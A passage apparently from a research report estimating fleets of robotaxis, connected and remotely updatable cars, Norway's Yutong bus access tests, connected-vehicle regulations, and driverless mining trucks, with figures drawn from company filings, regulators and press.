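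| Zoox | – | 332 | – |

Most of the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from company statements. The December 2025 figures for Waymo and Zoox come from recall notices to the American road-safety regulator. These figures are more reliable because the company has to count every affected vehicle, but they may include cars that carry no passengers.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, recalled about 3,500 cars in spring 2026 after one of them drove into floodwater (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, estimates that the company had 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo added about 90 to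 140 cars a month between December 2025 and October 2026. To reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, it would have to add around 1,500 a month, which looks unlikely.

Pony.ai's target is more believable. The Chinese company had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and wants 3,500 by the end of the year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730. That means adding about 240 a month, up from 180 a month so far in 2026. WeRide, another Chinese company, had about 600 of its robotaxis in the Middle East, according to its stock-exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) ("Inside information: unaudited results for the third quarter").

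The fleet of the Chinese internet company Baidu is harder to count. Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, but doesn't give the number of cars. If each car drove 270 kilometres a day, about as much as a Waymo in California, Baidu had around 1,400 cars. At 150 kilometres a day, it had about 2,500. Apollo Go's orders suggest the higher figure. City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* (2026) implies about 350,000 orders a week in early 2026. At 21 orders per car per day, the rate WeRide reports for its cars in China, that would take about 2,400 cars.

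The column for the end of 2025 adds up to about 6,600, close to a Goldman Sachs estimate of roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide in 2025, cited by Global Times (2026). The last column adds up to between 12,300 and 13,900, using Zoox's 2025 figure. Both totals leave out smaller operators.

### What the Texas register counts

In 2026, Texas began requiring companies to list their driverless vehicles in a public register. In June it listed 577 vehicles for Waymo and 317 for Avride, a smaller developer, according to the Serbian article *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026) ("Waymo dominates vehicle registrations"). Tesla had registered only 42 in May. By 11 November it had overtaken Waymo, with 1,302 vehicles to Waymo's 1,297, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) ("Robotaxis in Texas"). Later that month Tesla had more than 1,500, according to Texas Public Radio's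 *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

These numbers are less exact than they look, because the register lists vehicles that a company may run without a driver and doesn't show whether they are on the road (Asianet Newsable, *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys*). Tesla tends to add cars in batches, and registered 285 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, on 26 November alone (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs then on the list. The number in service could well be higher, since passengers don't report every car they see, but many of the listed cars were probably parked.

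Waymo's entries may also include cars that weren't carrying passengers. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a Bloomberg list of Waymo's fleets by city at the start of September. The list shows over 300 cars in Austin, 100 in Dallas, over 50 in Houston and dozens in San Antonio, or about 500 in Texas. Ten weeks later the register had 1,297. Some of the difference must be real growth. But if all 1,297 were carrying passengers, Texas would have had nearly a third of Waymo's fleet, which doesn't fit well with the 500 or so cars it had in September.

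### Nobody inside, or a safety driver

A robotaxi company normally enters a new city in stages. Employees first drive the cars by hand to map the streets. The software then drives while a safety driver sits ready to take over. Next, the company removes the safety driver, often for trips without passengers at first, and finally it offers paid rides. A fleet total can include cars at every stage, and none of the totals in the table is broken down by stage.

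In autumn 2026, Baidu's cars gave commercial rides with nobody at the wheel in Dubai, ran driverless tests on Hong Kong's airport island, and were still in open-road testing in London. WeRide's new Spanish licence only allows testing. City News Service's claim that today's Chinese robotaxis have "completely eliminated" safety operators is therefore too broad, at least for the companies' foreign fleets.

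Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a person inside can't drive it in the usual way. The 729 Model Ys on the Texas register in November have ordinary controls. According to Tesla Mag, the register doesn't show whether a safety employee rides in them.

Waymo has the longest public record of driving with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) ("Waymo adds 50 million autonomous miles every quarter"). In Waymo's own comparison, its cars have 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Luck can't explain a gap that large over so many miles.

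### What the car decides, and when it asks for help

Dispatch software at the company picks the passenger and the destination. The driving itself happens on computers in the car, because a car that depended on a mobile-phone connection would be dangerous whenever the signal dropped:

1. Cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scan the surroundings many times a second. Tesla relies on cameras.
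2. Software picks out the road users, lane markings and traffic lights. Waymo's software also compares what it detects with a detailed map.
3. The software predicts where each road user might go next and compares possible paths for the car.
4. It chooses a path, and control software steers, brakes and accelerates along it. The cycle then starts again.

The software cannot handle some situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or cones that seem to close every lane. The car then slows down or stops and contacts a person for *remote assistance*. That person looks at the car's camera images and answers a question, such as whether the road is closed, or proposes a path around the obstacle. The car still controls its own steering and braking, and it can reject a proposed path if its sensors show that the path is blocked.

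Stumpf writes that Waymo needs teleoperators to steer stuck cars remotely, but Waymo has long described its staff as advisers who do not drive. If they only advise, someone with access to the assistance system could send a car down a closed road or leave it blocking a junction by giving it wrong advice. That person could not normally drive it into a wall, because the car's own software would still brake.

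Remote advice can't help a car that has a flat tyre or one that floodwater has carried off the road, as happened to a Waymo in San Antonio, so someone has to go and fetch it. Remote advice also doesn't help much when a fault affects many cars at once, as when Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan.

### How many cars one assistant looks after

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state, collects the best public data on how often the cars need help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles and about four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter.

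Bloomberg lists over 1,200 Waymos in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and dozens in San Diego, for a total of about 2,150 in California. Each car therefore needed help a little less than once a day on average.

Few companies disclose how many assistants they employ:

- Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.
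- Pony.ai said in 2025 that it expected to reach one for every 30 by the end of that year.
- Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

At Waymo's ratio, California would need about 50 assistants on duty. The regulator's figures imply 73 stops an hour across the state, so each assistant would handle only one or two an hour. Assistants presumably also respond to requests from cars that are still moving, and requests cluster in heavy traffic. Even so, the same staff could probably support a larger Waymo fleet.

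The ratio includes only the people on duty at any one time, and a service that runs around the clock needs more than four full-time employees to fill one post. Filling seventy posts therefore takes about 300 people, or one for every ten cars, not counting the staff who clean, charge and repair the cars.

### From cars to rides

Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. With 2,150 cars, that is 24 rides per car per day. The true rate is probably a little lower, because Bloomberg's car counts for the two largest cities are minimums. With 2,500 cars in the state, it would be 20. WeRide's rate in China is very similar, at 21 orders per car per day with a maximum of 33, although the two companies serve quite different cities.

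Waymo's cars outside California seem to give far fewer rides each than those in California. Stumpf puts the company's total at more than half a million paid rides a week, of which about 357,000 are in California. The remaining 143,000 or so, spread over roughly 1,700 cars, come to about 12 rides per car per day. Many of those cars are in cities where the service has recently opened.

Herger's estimate of 4 million Waymo rides a month is therefore much too high. It starts from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone and scales that figure up to the national fleet. But the regulator counted about 1.3 million a month in all of California in July and August, so the 1.4 million is more likely a statewide figure from a busier month.

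Miles are a poor measure of work because the cars drive so many of them empty. The table gives the regulator's figures as Hubbard reports them, except that the second-quarter figures are calculated back from the reported changes.

| Waymo in California | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33.3 million |
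| Share of miles with no passenger | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |

Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter, but its miles with passengers rose by only about 4%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been driving around areas where the service had not opened yet, and that a pause in motorway driving may have left cars in the wrong places. The data don't show which explanation is right. Drivers for Uber and similar services also cover many miles without a passenger, about 39% of their total in 2018 according to the California Air Resources Board. Waymo's share was about the same in spring and clearly higher by autumn.

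A driverless taxi in California drove about 168 miles a day, 88 of them with a passenger. At an average of 15 miles an hour in city traffic, that takes about eleven hours, longer than most human drivers' shifts.

Robotaxis provide well under 1% of the world's ride-hailing trips, though their share is much higher in a few cities, such as San Francisco. If all 13,900 cars in the highest estimate completed 24 rides a day, they would provide about 330,000 rides a day. Uber alone reported 3.5 billion trips, including food deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025, or 38 million a day, and China's Didi handles even more.

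### Lorries on public roads

Driverless lorries are at a much earlier stage than robotaxis. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, reports that autonomous lorries share Texan roads with ordinary traffic, some with no backup driver. Aurora, the best-known American developer, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's maker, although the software kept driving. Aurora has said it wants more than 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026. Two hundred would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the roughly 3 million tractor-trailers in the United States.

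Motorways are simpler than city streets in that they have no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. But a loaded lorry at 65 miles an hour needs about 160 metres to stop, so its sensors have to recognise stationary objects from far away. A driverless lorry also can't safely stop in its lane on a motorway to wait for advice, as a robotaxi usually can on a quiet street. Developers mostly run the lorries between depots near motorway exits, where people couple the trailers and load the goods.

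Pony.ai earned slightly more from lorries than from robotaxis in the third quarter of 2026, $18.0 million against $17.8 million. The lorry figure doesn't show how much of the freight was driverless, because a lorry earns the same fee for its load with or without a safety driver, and the company doesn't report revenue from the two separately.

### Delivery vans and pavement robots

In China, several companies make small electric vans with no cab. A typical one carries parcels at moderate speed from a sorting centre to a neighbourhood delivery station, along a route the operator has already mapped. Staff load and unload the van, and a courier usually takes the parcels to the door.

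Driverless delivery vans probably outnumber robotaxis, though there is less evidence for the number of vans. Neolix, one of the largest makers, said in late 2025 that it had deployed more than 10,000 vans, when there were about 7,000 robotaxis worldwide. Neolix's figure is its own cumulative count, so fewer vans may be in use, but it also excludes vans from Rino.ai and other makers. Robotaxi fleets had grown past 12,000 by autumn 2026, but vans would still outnumber them if the whole industry had deployed just a few thousand more since late 2025.

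Some published totals mix vans with other vehicles. WeRide reported about 4,100 "Level 4" vehicles in its filing, meaning vehicles that can drive without human supervision within set areas and conditions. About 1,800 of them are not robotaxis, and the company's other products include small buses and street sweepers. Beijing's test zone has more than 1,500 vehicles serving eight uses, including robotaxi service, delivery, patrols and mobile shops, according to Global Times. Adding the zone's total to the companies' fleet totals would count many vehicles twice, because Baidu and Pony.ai both operate there.

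Pavement robots, which are smaller still, look like cool boxes on wheels. They carry a meal or a bag of groceries at about walking pace and unlock the lid when the customer arrives. Starship Technologies said in autumn 2025 that it had about 2,700, and Serve Robotics said that December that it had built 2,000. With smaller operators included, the world total was probably above 5,000. Like the vans, these robots have no arms, so a restaurant worker has to put the food in. An AI system directing them could move goods between people but could not pick anything up.

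## Connected passenger cars

About 338 million passenger cars had an active built-in mobile connection at the end of 2025, roughly 26,000 times the number of robotaxis. The maker can usually use that connection to see where a car is, and often to lock it or change its software. Hardly any of these cars are approved to drive without a person at the wheel.

### How many cars a maker can reach

The figure of 338 million connected cars comes from the research firm Berg Insight, as I-Connect007 reports. A year earlier, Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025) gave 286.6 million, so the total rose by about 51 million, or 18%. Makers shipped 72.6 million connected cars in 2025, or 83% of all new cars. The difference of about 21 million between shipments and growth presumably consists of scrapped cars and lapsed subscriptions.

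Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* puts the 2024 total higher, at 362 million, or 20.5% of the cars on the road. That total seems to include cars with an inactive connection. The forecast for 2030 is 841 million, which implies growth of about 15% a year and about 417 million connected cars at the end of 2025.

Fewer cars can receive *over-the-air updates*, which are software updates sent over a network without a workshop visit. The market-data firm JATO, in *What global adoption trends for SDVs reveal about automotive competition*, examined new cars in 45 countries in the first half of 2026. Nearly 90% of battery-electric cars could receive such updates, compared with about 49% of combustion cars. Battery-electric cars made up 17% of the total, so about 56% of all the new cars could receive them.

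JATO doesn't separate updates to the driving functions from updates to the entertainment system, so the number of cars that can receive updates to their driving functions is very uncertain. According to the International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* (2026), only battery-electric models so far combine a centralised design with extensive updating. JATO's market shares suggest that people bought about 42 million battery-electric cars from 2021 to 2025, if total car sales averaged 80 million a year. Perhaps 35 million of those can receive updates.

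That is a low estimate, because some combustion cars also get updates to more than their screens. BMW alone was sending updates to over 7.5 million cars by about 2024, according to ABI Research's *Tesla Uses OTA Updates for Feature Upgrades, Bug Fixes*, and most of those can't have been electric. At the other extreme, if every car with over-the-air updates counted, the total would be 145 to 190 million. (The range is wide partly because JATO's "34%" increase since 2021 could mean per cent or percentage points.)

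Finally, the car must be able to steer, brake and accelerate by electronic command. Any car with *combined driver assistance*, which keeps it in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, must be able to do all three. There is no good count of such cars in use. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had combined driver assistance by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official quoted by Global Times. The last row of the table applies that share to the row above, but the share is a guess for older cars and for cars in other countries.

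| Passenger cars in use at the end of 2025 | Millions |
|---|---|
| With a built-in mobile connection | 340–420 |
| Of these, able to receive updates to driving functions | 35–190 |
| Of these, able to steer, brake and accelerate by electronic command | 25–135 |

The true values in the last two rows are probably in the lower half of their ranges, since many makers still update little more than the screen and navigation. Many other cars can steer electronically but need a workshop visit for new driving software, so the table leaves them out.

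### From the maker's server to the wheels

A conventional car has a separate small computer for each function, such as lighting, braking or climate control. According to the IEA, newer designs have fewer of these and put them under central computers, so one update can change much more of the car. Many carmakers use a mix of the two designs and keep dedicated controllers for the most safety-critical functions.

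The table traces a command from the carmaker's server into the car. The last column assumes someone acting remotely with the carmaker's full authority, which could be the carmaker itself, a government that compels it, or an intruder who has taken over its systems.

| Part | What it does | What the remote party could change |
|---|---|---|
| Telematics unit | Links the car to the maker's servers by mobile network | Lock or unlock the doors, read the car's location and, on some models, stop it from restarting |
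| Gateway | Decides which messages pass between the outside link and the car's internal networks | The filtering rules, if the gateway accepts remote updates |
| Battery and motor controllers | Control how much power is available | Range and power; in the worst case, whether the car moves at all |
| Driving computers | Turn camera and sensor data into steering, braking and speed commands | How the car behaves when driver assistance is on |
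| Steering and brake actuators | Carry out the commands, within limits that their own controllers set | The limits, but only on cars that can update these controllers remotely |
| Mechanical backup | Connects the steering wheel to the front wheels and the pedal to the brakes | Nothing |

Carmakers already use some of these powers openly. According to ABI Research, Tesla sold American owners of one Model Y version a software upgrade that added 30 miles of range for $1,000 or 50 miles for $1,600. OKdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports that General Motors can prevent a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed, while the driver can still brake and steer.

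A maker normally *signs* an update, which means attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The car checks the code and rejects altered software. It then installs the update, usually while parked. Xiaomi's SU7 can update the entire car in 30 minutes and keeps a backup copy in case something fails, according to *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2024-2025*. A signature shows who approved the software but not whether it is harmless, so it doesn't protect against someone who controls the signing.

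Ordinary cars have no remote steering function. A remote party could change how the assistance software drives, but couldn't steer the car live unless an update added that ability. In nearly all cars, a driver can also overpower the steering motor and stop the car with the brake pedal. A few recent models have no steering shaft and rely on duplicate electronics. Either kind of backup helps only if someone is in the driver's seat.

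Outsiders have occasionally gained some of the maker's remote control over its cars. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after two researchers remotely cut the power of a moving Jeep and interfered with its brakes. In 2024 another group reported a flaw, since fixed, that had let them locate, unlock and start millions of Kias, though most Kias still need a driver to move.

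### Stopping a car and sending it somewhere

Someone with remote access can disable a car with a single function, such as blocking a restart. They can send it across a city only if it has cameras that see all round it, software that can handle junctions as well as lanes, and enough charge. If the car is plugged in, someone at the car has to unplug it first.

Combined driver assistance on its own falls well short of this, because it mostly follows a lane. *Navigation-based assistance* also changes lanes and takes exits along a route the driver has chosen, and the better versions handle city streets. The official quoted by Global Times put its share in China at 34.2%. If Chinese buyers take about 20 million new cars a year, roughly 14 million of them have combined driver assistance and 7 million have the navigation-based kind. These are sales of equipped cars, and some owners may never turn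 the function on.

Tesla's supervised driving software can follow a route from door to door in many places, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla said in January 2026 that about 1.1 million customers had bought or subscribed to the software, and the number has probably grown since. At the rate just estimated, China adds about 1.1 million cars with navigation-based assistance every two months. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Tesla's excludes the millions of its cars whose owners haven't paid for the software.

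Supervised cars check that the driver is paying attention, and they slow down and stop if nobody responds. The check is software, so someone with the maker's authority might be able to remove it. The car would then keep driving with nobody to correct its mistakes, and it is hard to say how far it would get. Tesla's robotaxi fleet includes Model Ys with ordinary controls, which suggests that a privately owned car's hardware can be good enough, but those cars work in limited areas and have staff to help them.

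Few private cars can take responsibility for the driving, even temporarily. With "Level 3" systems, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when alerted. McKinsey's *The automotive software and electronics market through 2035* found that few makers had launched such cars and that the technology was spreading more slowly than expected. Global Times reported that a fleet of Level 3 Arcfox cars in China had covered just over 150,000 kilometres by October 2026; Waymo's cars drive that far in a few hours.

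### The Norwegian bus tests

The best public test of what a vehicle maker can access remotely was done on buses. In summer 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding region, drove two electric buses into a chamber inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

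The Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, but the VDL bus couldn't. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the Yutong bus's mobile link, through a Romanian SIM card, gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and others use, but its provider has since fixed them.

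Ruter established that Yutong had access to the buses and inferred that a shutdown was possible. Fortune slightly overstated this when it reported that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Ruter reported no case of Yutong misusing the link. Nobody could have used the link to steer a bus into an accident, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* ("Finland has bought many Chinese electric buses with a 'kill switch'").

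Norway had about 850 Yutong buses at the time, according to EVMagz. Yutong had exported nearly 110,000 worldwide, Thubron reports in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*. Nobody has published how many of those accept remote updates, though Singapore says its existing Yutong buses do not.

Yutong calls a remote shutdown technically impossible, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. It cites a September 2026 audit by the accountancy firm EY for Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, and says it got top marks on several measures, including compliance with United Nations rules on cybersecurity and updates. Such marks don't contradict Ruter's finding, because a maker that manages updates safely still has access to the bus. Movia announced the same month that it would tighten security, as Hemmer-Hansen (2026)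 reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* ("Norwegian researchers drove a Chinese electric bus into a disused mine").

Yutong has a stronger case when it objects to being singled out. Ruter says its findings apply to connected vehicles in general, and Thubron quotes a Movia executive as saying that electric cars can also "in principle" be deactivated remotely if their software is online.

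The bus was fairly easy to protect because its systems had little connection with one another and only one route led from outside to the critical functions. Ruter could therefore isolate the bus, or hold back updates to inspect them first. It compared the bus's functions to those of a car from 2016 and warned that later models with more driver support would be harder to secure. Some Finnish operators have disconnected their buses, and MTV Uutiset reports that they lose remote fault diagnosis and may have trouble with repairs under warranty. About a quarter of the buses in the Helsinki region are Yutongs.

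Norway's transport ministry responded in August 2026 with proposals including guidance for public buyers of buses and a security exception to the rule that new buses must be emission-free, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) ("Fears that foreign buses could threaten Norwegian security"). Consultation on the proposals ran until 19 November.

### Rules for connected cars

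The United States has gone further than Norway with a rule that the Commerce Department adopted in January 2025, though mainly out of concern that connected cars can collect sensitive information about their owners. The rule bans most Chinese-developed software in connected cars from model year 2027 and restricts hardware from model year 2030, as AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports. It also applies to Russia. It covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world and those that let it drive itself, according to Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026).

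The rule governs who controls the software from now on more than what is already in the code. Makers may keep Chinese software if a non-Chinese company took it over before 17 March 2026, as Jacobs explains in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*. That makes sense if the main worry is future updates, but it does little about a weakness left in the old code.

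Makers have had mixed results in seeking permission to keep selling:

- Volvo, which is majority-owned by China's Geely, received an authorisation.
- Polestar, also under Geely's control, did not, and will stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027, according to Shaikh in *US Could Ban China-Linked Connected Cars as Bipartisan Push Gathers Steam*.
- Ford applied for its Chinese-built Lincoln Nautilus. It says the software comes from the United States and is only installed in China.

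Before the rule was final, the car-parts association Mema asked whether it would apply to "a single line of code", since global teams write much of the software. The Commerce Department doesn't publish its decisions on individual companies. Power Progress suspects that Volvo and Polestar fared differently because of how each develops and manages its software.

Congress may write the restrictions into law. On 3 December 2026 the sponsors of the Connected Vehicle Security Act announced an agreement in principle between members of both houses and parties, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042* says the bill would bar sales by carmakers that are at least 20% Chinese-owned, with the threshold falling to 15% from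 2030 and waivers possible. Mercedes-Benz, whose Chinese shareholders own just under 20%, falls below the first threshold. It supports the bill, as does the association representing most large carmakers in the United States.

These measures reduce the number of American cars that a Chinese company could update or disable. They don't remove remote access, so an intruder in an American maker's systems would have the same access to its cars as before.

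The European Union has so far moved more slowly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in 18 sectors, including connected and automated vehicles, but these could be used only after a formal risk assessment. Member states and the European Parliament still had to negotiate the text, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the plan protectionist. In November, 14 members of the Parliament asked for a security review of the Chinese carmaker BYD, which had sold about 284,000 cars in Europe in nine months. BYD's reply, reported in Motor1's *Europe Wants BYD Investigated Over Spying Fears. Company Responds*, did not address the question about updates but said that the company does not make its European customers' data available to anyone in China.

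A Chinese national standard published in July 2026 requires new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management (Kong, 2026, *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*). It applies to newly approved models from January 2027. If the share of cars with driver assistance stays at its July level, the standard would eventually cover 70.5% of the cars sold in China, and makers could not leave the connection out of them. Separate binding rules on how makers update vehicle software took effect in January 2026, according to *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026*.

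## Driverless haul trucks, ore trains and tractors

Mines used driverless vehicles long before taxi companies did. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of mining machines, has sold driverless *haul trucks* since 2008, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). A haul truck carries ore, coal or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or dump, usually without leaving the mine. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) reported 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, about 2.7 times as many as two years earlier.

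### How many trucks there are, and who makes them

GlobalData, a research firm, tracks the trucks mine by mine. The country figures for 2024 and 2025 come from GlobalData, as Mining Technology reports them.

| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Australia | 927 | 1,024 | – |
| Canada | – | 344 | – |
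| Chile | – | 208 | – |
| World without China | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |

China accounted for 95% of the increase in the last year. Growth in the rest of the world slowed from 15% to 6%.

These totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment to drive themselves but may still have human drivers. GlobalData's summary doesn't count these separately, but there can't be very many outside China. The American maker Caterpillar had 827 driverless trucks working at the end of 2025, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026), and Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th in April 2026. Together that is 1,827, almost the whole non-Chinese total. Some of Komatsu's trucks have probably been retired, but other suppliers have trucks too, including 78 converted ones at Australia's Roy Hill mine, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

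GlobalData's count for China is probably too low. China Energy News (2026) reported in January that more than 4,000 driverless trucks were running there at the end of 2025, and a later China Energy News (2026) article calls that count incomplete. EACON, the largest Chinese supplier of driving systems for mines, had about 2,300 trucks running then. By September 2026 its system was on around 3,500, according to *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026). Its rival CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles, mostly in China, according to *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (Reuters, 2026). Together the two fleets total about 5,200, well above GlobalData's figure for the whole country.

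Zhang (2026) reports that EACON claimed more than half of the Chinese market at the end of 2025; its 2,300 trucks out of 4,000 in China would be 58%. If its share was still between 50 and 58% in September 2026, China had 6,000 to 7,000 driverless trucks that month and the world had 8,000 to 9,000. These estimates are rough because company totals can include trucks that are still in testing or no longer in use. Pitts notes that CiDi's most recent figure, more than 1,900, counts shipments.

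Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how many of these trucks there would be. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, counted 1,070 in 2022 and cited a forecast of just over 1,800 by the end of 2025. In 2025 Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, but GlobalData's count passed that number within a year. Wang Danshi of the China National Coal Association now expects more than 10,000 in China alone by 2026 or 2027.

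In 2024 Caterpillar and Komatsu had made 74% of the driverless trucks whose brand was known, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024). Two years later the Chinese makers Tonly and LGMG had overtaken both. EACON and CiDi mostly supply driving systems for trucks that such companies build. Caterpillar's driverless fleet still grew by 20% in 2025. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) reports a target of more than 2,000 trucks by 2030, which would require about the same growth every year.

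Chinese driverless trucks are much smaller than those elsewhere, so truck counts overstate China's share of carrying capacity. Komatsu's most common driverless model carries 290 tonnes. The electric trucks at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia carry 90 tonnes, according to Huanqiu, and their developer called them the largest of their kind. If loads averaged 80 tonnes in China and 250 tonnes elsewhere, the Chinese trucks in GlobalData's counts could carry about 310,000 tonnes at once and the others about 460,000. With 6,000 to 7,000 trucks, China's capacity would be level with the others' or slightly ahead.

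### How a driverless mine works

A mine needs a precise digital map of its roads, loading areas and dumps before trucks can run without drivers. Digging changes the site every day, so the map needs regular updates. At Yimin, the trucks collect data for the map, which the developer says can update within minutes.

Each truck finds its position by satellite. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, so the mine sets up a receiver at a known point, measures the error there and sends the trucks a correction by radio, which reduces the error to a few centimetres. The trucks use radar, lidar or cameras to detect obstacles that aren't on the map, such as a fallen rock.

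Software in a control room assigns each truck to an excavator and a destination. It normally also reserves the stretch of road ahead of each truck, so two trucks don't use the same narrow section at once. When the excavator is free, its operator calls the next truck, which reverses into position. The operator fills and releases the truck, which drives to the crusher or dump, tips its load and comes back.

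In *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Cooper, 2026), Albert Hu, CiDi's chief executive, says that a mine needs good decisions for the whole fleet, whereas a self-driving car only has to make good decisions for itself. If a truck breaks down on a narrow road, for example, the software has to decide which trucks wait and which go around. Electric trucks also need a charging schedule so that too many don't run low at once. At the Zhundong coal mine, 120 electric trucks share 28 charging points.

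People still operate most excavators, either from the cab or remotely. CiDi's most popular package combines driverless trucks with remotely operated excavators. Digging is harder to automate than driving because the bucket meets rock of unknown hardness and the pile collapses in ways that are hard to predict. A Chinese review, *Green, safe, efficient and low-carbon development path of open-pit coal mines* (2026), lists the technology for fully unmanned mines among the industry's unsolved problems.

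People also drive the bulldozers, water trucks and pickups. Many mines keep driverless trucks in a separate zone, but some mix them with ordinary traffic. CiDi says 56 driverless trucks shared the roads with about 500 crewed vehicles at one coal mine in north-west China.

### Staff per truck and output

One CiDi operator can monitor around 100 trucks, Hu told Reuters. Pitts warns against treating that ratio as a general standard. The ratio also excludes everyone who works around the trucks. The table applies it to a mine with 100 trucks that runs day and night, assuming each post takes four employees and one excavator serves five trucks.

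| Employees | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 400 | 0 |
| Remote monitors | 0 | 4 |
| Excavator operators | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 480 | 84 |

Raising the ratio to 200 trucks per monitor would cut only two more workers, while automating the excavators could cut most of the other 80. The table omits the repair crews and the technicians who maintain the radio network and the map.

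Driverless trucks move about as much material as crewed ones, or somewhat more. China Energy News reports that they moved 98% as much at one Chinese coal mine and 107% as much at another, and the operator of the Yimin mine claims 120%. All three figures come from companies or officials with an interest in the technology. The mine with the 107% figure also reportedly cut the time per trip by 35%, which should have raised output by about half if the trucks had spent as many hours making trips. They may spend longer waiting or charging, or the two figures may have different baselines.

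In Australia most of the gain comes from longer hours, since a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for meal breaks or shift changes. The mining company Rio Tinto has said each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a crewed one.

### The AutoHaul railway

Rio Tinto has also automated the trains that take its iron ore to the coast. Its AutoHaul system in the Pilbara region of Western Australia links 16 mines to four port terminals over more than 1,700 kilometres of track, according to the company. The trains are 2.4 kilometres long. Hitachi Rail's *A critical 24/7 operation* gives the average return journey as 800 kilometres, which takes about 40 hours, including loading and dumping.

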